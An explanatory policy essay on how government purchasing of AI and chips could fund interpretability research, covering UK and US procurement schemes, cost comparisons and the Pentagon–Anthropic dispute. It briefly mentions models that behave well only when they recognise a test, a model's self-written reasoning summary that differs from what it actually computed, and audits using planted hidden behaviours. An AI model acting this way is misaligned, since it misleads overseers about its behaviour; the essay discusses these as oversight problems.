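Britain is now trying an advance commitment in AI. Its government initially promised to spend £100 million on inference chips, which run trained models, from British start-ups if the chips met set performance standards. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes the scheme as a "first customer" promise modelled on the purchase of Covid vaccines. Liz Kendall, the science secretary, conceded that the amount sounded small next to American and Chinese spending.

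In June 2026 the commitment grew to £150 million, as part of a £400 million chip purchase for a new national supercomputer, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The government planned to award it that summer, and the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* named Fractile and OLIX as companies that might benefit. That is too recent for any effect on private research to be visible by December 2026.

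It is also unclear who can compete. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) notes that the announcement refers to "innovative startups" and "British firms" without explaining whether these are separate groups. A rule favouring British companies could exclude the best chip and would make the scheme a worse test of whether advance commitments improve technology.

Even a success will be hard to attribute to the government's order, because the same plan includes £120 million to help hardware companies innovate and up to £150 million of public money for an investment fund, and a chip start-up might receive all three kinds of support. The best evidence will be whether private data centres order the winning chips afterwards. £150 million is a large order for a start-up, but OpenAI spent more than that on research and development every four days, on average, in 2025.

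### What did the successes have in common?

In the strongest cases, the buyer could test whether the product worked. Missile components had to survive trials, and vaccines had to protect against particular strains. Still, a specification can be testable without measuring what the buyer cares about. LEED was easy to check, for example, but it mostly gives points for design features, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

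The government was also the main early buyer, taking all the integrated circuits sold in 1962 and most of the lasers sold through the 1960s. As the government's share of American semiconductor purchases fell, reaching 12 percent by 1977, companies became less willing to make special versions for the military. Two years later the Pentagon started a research programme to get the fast chips it wanted, and its expected cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The green building rules seem to have worked with the government buying a smaller share, but they promoted a standard that private developers could already profit from.

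Companies also had good reason to expect payment. Vaccine makers had contracts, chip makers received money as they worked, and defence contractors had seen earlier winners of research competitions get production orders. It is harder to give companies this confidence when a product is many years away. Kremer and colleagues note that politicians have little reason to work on a commitment whose benefits will come only after they leave office, and a company may doubt that their successors will honour it.

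These cases are well known partly because they succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted the first purchases that failed. The technology was also already within reach in each case when the large orders came. Hughes had demonstrated its laser, Kilby had built his circuit, and the pneumococcal vaccines were in trials.

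## Could government purchasing increase interpretability work?

Early interpretability tools, such as Goodfire's, already exist. A federal agency could order them, or hire a specialist firm to examine a model the agency relies on. Alternatively, when it buys ordinary AI systems, such as chatbots or software that sorts intelligence reports, it could favour developers that can explain how their systems work.

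The government could buy interpretability tools, which would pay firms that work only on interpretability. It could also favor more interpretable systems when it buys AI, but this would lead to research only if developers expected the research to win them more contracts.

### How could an agency count opacity as a cost?

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies comparing bids should count the possible hidden weaknesses of a poorly understood system as part of its cost. Suppose two companies each offer a defence agency a system for sorting reports of cyberattacks. Company A has done little interpretability work. Company B charges more, but it has studied its model's internals closely enough that the agency expects half as many serious failures from its system.

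| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 million | $108 million |
| Chance of a serious failure | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of a serious failure | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected cost of failure | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total for comparison | $120 million | $118 million |

The agency would choose B and pay $8 million more. B could charge up to $10 million more than A and still win, so its interpretability work could add at most $10 million to its price.

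The result depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. B's research has to prevent at least 40 percent of the expected losses to justify its higher price. If it prevents only a third of them, A has the lower total expected cost, at $120 million compared with $121.3 million for B. A is also the better purchase if its chance of failure is 5 percent, because halving that risk saves $5 million, which is less than the extra price of B.

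Companies that lose federal contracts can challenge the decision before the Government Accountability Office, and A would have good grounds if the agency had guessed. The agency could defend an observable cost more easily. If A's system needed 20 extra employees to check its output, at $150,000 each per year for four years, the agency could add $12 million to A's bid.

Agencies could try this without a new law. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets them compare offers using what vendors disclose about their models, as long as the request for bids lists the relevant criteria.

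### What do agencies ask AI vendors for now?

That memo, from December 2025, followed two from that April, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. It covers large language models and requires agencies to put terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in their contracts. For each purchase, the agency must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased output. For some uses it may want more, such as the vendor's standing instructions to the model or bias test results. An agency can collect all of this without learning anything about the model's internal workings.

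OMB also told agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This protects trade secrets, but most interpretability tools need access to the weights or the internal activity they produce. The memo doesn't apply to purchases for national security systems, where the Federation particularly wants interpretable AI. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so it gives developers little reason to start research that may take five years.

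The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has written its own AI clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, came closer to requiring explanations. Systems that reasoned through a problem or searched for information would have had to summarise the steps between the user's input and their answer. Vendors would also have had to provide, on request, documents about the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters".

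A summary of steps helps an official check which documents a system consulted. It is much weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer, because the model may write the summary itself. Claude described adding numbers by the schoolbook method, but researchers had traced a different one. A summary like that could have satisfied the draft. The request for documents covered only "existing commercial documentation", so it wouldn't have required new research.

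GSA revised the clause twice after hearing from industry. The June version exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including that the clause could exclude open-source AI.

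The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its output less truthful. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's commercial agreements, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Neither account mentions a duty to explain a model's internals.

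Agencies can build on these terms. An agency that can test a model whenever it likes can at least catch bad behaviour that shows up in the output. But vendors got several terms softened, even though those terms would have cost them much less than a research programme, so they would probably fight an expensive interpretability requirement harder.

AI companies have also offered their products to federal agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 as well, and Google priced its Gemini package at 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably hoped officials would get used to their products and pay full price later. While such an offer lasts, an agency has almost no payment to withhold, though it can still threaten to buy from another company later.

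### Does the government fund interpretability research directly?

Under the AI Action Plan, DARPA would run its interpretability programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The programme would also cover robustness to attack and "AI control", meaning ways to limit the damage a model can do if it misbehaves. The plan also recommends a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. It sets no budget for the programme or the hackathon.

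DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded methods for explaining a system's decisions to its users. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, assesses the security of battlefield AI by attacking it. The Federation's proposed research agreements would add interpretability researchers to exercises like this. On the civilian side, the National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric, the service that lets outside researchers study large models.

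Research funding gives companies less assurance of a customer than a purchase order does. The Action Plan doesn't say which agency would buy an interpretability tool after DARPA had paid for a prototype, so companies can't count on the production orders that used to follow defence research contracts. They also usually couldn't claim the research tax credit for work that DARPA funded.

### How much would a vendor spend to win a contract?

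Federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?*. If that covers three full years, the average is about $1.9 billion a year. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024) cite a similar figure, over $2 billion in contracts for fiscal 2022, in *The Federal Government’s Power of the Purse*. Both totals cover all kinds of AI, so only part of the money could have gone to developers of large language models.

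Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Nolan reports, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, it took in as much in about three weeks as the federal government spent on AI in an average year. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that share also held in the first half, they paid an average of roughly $800 million each in those six months.

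Federal spending has probably grown since 2024. British government spending nearly doubled in a year, reaching £1.17 billion in 2025, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. But Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so the federal government is very likely a smaller part of the market than it was.

A developer doesn't need the government to be its largest customer, though. It will meet a contract requirement if:

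added chance of winning × profit margin × contract value > cost of complying

Suppose a contract is worth $500 million, the developer keeps 30 percent of that as profit before the cost of complying, and meeting an interpretability requirement raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The most it would spend is:

0.20 × 0.30 × $500 million = $30 million

For a $500 million contract, the limit is $30 million, which would pay for six researchers over five years at $1 million a year each, including computing. That would be a substantial addition to most interpretability teams, but $500 million is a very large contract. The limit falls to $3 million for a $50 million contract and to 6 cents for a $1 contract, so a developer charging $1 would comply only for the sake of later sales.

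Agencies could increase the incentive by using the same interpretability requirement. If ten agencies, each with a $50 million contract, wrote separate requirements, a developer might have to spend separately on each one, and no single contract would justify spending more than $3 million. If the agencies shared a requirement, one research project could help the developer win all ten contracts, which would justify spending up to $30 million on it.

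Competition can also multiply the effect. Suppose three developers bid for the $500 million contract, and each would be 20 percentage points less likely to win if it were the only one that didn't comply. Each could then justify spending up to $30 million to comply, or $90 million in total, although the government would buy only one system. The bidders would try to recover some of this through higher prices.

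The $30 million is an upper limit. A developer that sees a 50 percent chance that the next administration will drop the requirement before awarding the contract should spend at most $15 million. It also has no reason to spend $30 million on research if a $500,000 report would satisfy the agency.

Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter" would give companies that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Clearances and data could be worth more to a frontier developer than the profit on an ordinary contract, and the Treasury wouldn't have to pay higher prices to provide them. But someone would still have to decide which companies lead on safety.

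### What happened when the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026, it asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors' use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

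Arbel cites this dispute as evidence that federal purchasing can be "incredibly consequential even for market-leading AI labs". It was serious enough that Anthropic went to court and listed the continuing legal fight among the risks in its October prospectus. But the lost contract can't explain much of the dispute's importance to the company, because even its full value of $200 million was just over two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

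The supply-chain label threatened far more. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reports, and all three have large defence contracts. If the label had forced them to choose between Claude and the Pentagon, Anthropic could have lost billions of dollars. This kind of pressure depends on the government's power over other companies, which an agency wouldn't have if it merely preferred interpretable models.

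Anthropic also didn't give in, and its sales kept growing very quickly. A developer willing to give up a $200 million contract to keep two restrictions might also turn down a contract to avoid a requirement it disliked. But Anthropic was defending principles it had stated publicly, and most developers would probably find it easier to compromise on a reporting requirement.

The dispute is also a warning that the government may use its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions on a model than the developer judges safe, as it did here. GSA's March draft followed soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft would have given agencies a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and it barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's policies.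 Crowell & Moring report that GSA dropped the broad licence in June.

The Pentagon may still value interpretability, since a military buyer that wants a model to follow every lawful order has good reason to want to know whether it will. But the same knowledge could help a buyer find and remove the developer's safety restrictions. Developers also can't be confident that a government that rewards caution today will still reward it under the next administration, or even the next defence secretary.

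### Can agencies judge what they are buying?

A preference for interpretable AI works only if officials can tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities about how they buy AI. Some didn't know what to ask vendors, and others couldn't interpret the technical details they had asked for. One privacy specialist described asking for a model's R-squared value, a measure of how well its predictions fit the data, and wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

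Vendors often refused to answer, saying the information was proprietary. When a director named Rebecca in one city got that response to a basic question about a model's performance, she used her authority under city policy to cancel the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

Much of the AI that cities used also never went through a formal review. Cities usually review only purchases above a certain price, so employees could start using free or cheap AI tools without telling anyone. The near-free federal offers at least came through a central agency. But if an agency bases its scrutiny on price, a $1 chatbot will get very little, even if it does sensitive work.

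The study is small, its interviews ended in June 2024, and a federal agency can call on more experts than a city can. But Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that year that individual federal agencies lacked the capacity to evaluate AI vendors properly and had to rely on the vendors. Interpretability would be harder to assess than most of what these officials struggled with, because specialists still disagree about which methods work.

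Officials who can't judge a vendor's answer tend to check only that they have received one. Under the December memo, a vendor can meet the requirement for user feedback with a general email inbox. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If OMB added interpretability to the list of required documents, developers would probably add a section to a report they already publish, and officials would check only that the section was there.

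State contracts also contain very little about how AI works. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77 percent were boilerplate and 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, mostly through audit rights and reporting duties. A separate set of more than 600 state contracts lasted an average of seven years, so a state that does not ask for access to a model may have to wait years for another chance.

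A bad government contract can do a lot of damage. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93 percent and note that the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. But the state could have discovered the problem without interpretability, by having an official check a few hundred accusations by hand. An agency with little expertise and a limited budget should therefore pay for ordinary tests first, and use interpretability for problems those tests can miss, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test.

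More than four fifths of the contracts in the larger set came through a joint purchasing programme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. One well-staffed team could therefore write a good requirement for dozens of governments, though a bad requirement would spread the same way.

### Would specialist firms do more research?

Government purchasing is more likely to increase interpretability work at specialist firms than at frontier developers, because a contract too small to matter much to a frontier developer could pay for much of a specialist firm's research. Suppose an agency has $20 million to spend on a tool for finding hidden behaviour in AI models. It could pay two small firms $2.5 million each to build prototypes, then place a $15 million order with the firm whose prototype is better.

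If each firm has an even chance of winning the order and would keep 70 percent of it after paying to deliver the software, each can justify spending another $5.25 million on research because of the order. With the prototype money, the total is $7.75 million per firm, or $15.5 million for both. The agency would get at most 78 cents of extra research per dollar, less than the 98 cents estimated for a refundable tax credit for small firms. But it would also own a working tool, which the winner could show to banks and hospitals.

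The agency would have to test the prototypes on models in which its own experts had planted hidden behaviours, and the firms shouldn't know what the behaviours were. Given the *AuditBench* results, it should pay only for a tool that finds more than a good questioner can without looking inside the model. Such tests may not predict success on natural behaviours, so the agency should start with a $20 million order instead of a $200 million one.

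Access is a more immediate obstacle. A tool that reads a model's internal activity is useless to an agency that can only send the model prompts. An agency could use such a tool on models it has trained or on American models that anyone can download, but many downloadable Chinese models would conflict with the GSA clause's rules on foreign control. For a closed model, the contract would have to let the specialist work on the developer's computers, so that the weights stayed with the developer.

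The specialist also has to remain independent. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in 2026, and an agency would have less reason to trust Goodfire's audit of OpenAI's models if OpenAI owned the firm. Regular government orders could make it easier for a specialist to turn down an offer, though probably not one as large as $5 billion.

### Would frontier developers respond?

Frontier developers are unlikely to start large new research programmes to win federal contracts. Even the $30 million in the example requires a very large contract, a clear advantage for the company that complies, and an official who can recognise real interpretability work. Current federal purchases rarely meet all three conditions. A national security agency comes closest, because it has more technical staff and may be willing to pay much more for a model it can trust. But it could keep its requirements secret, and other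 developers would then learn little from them.

Agencies have a much better chance of getting access for outside researchers. A developer that already has an interpretability team and secure computers could let a government-approved specialist examine its model for far less than $30 million. Officials could also verify that a developer had provided access more easily than they could verify that it understood its model. Some developers would deny access to protect their secrets, but if at least one serious bidder agreed, the others would have to weigh that protection against the risk of losing the contract.
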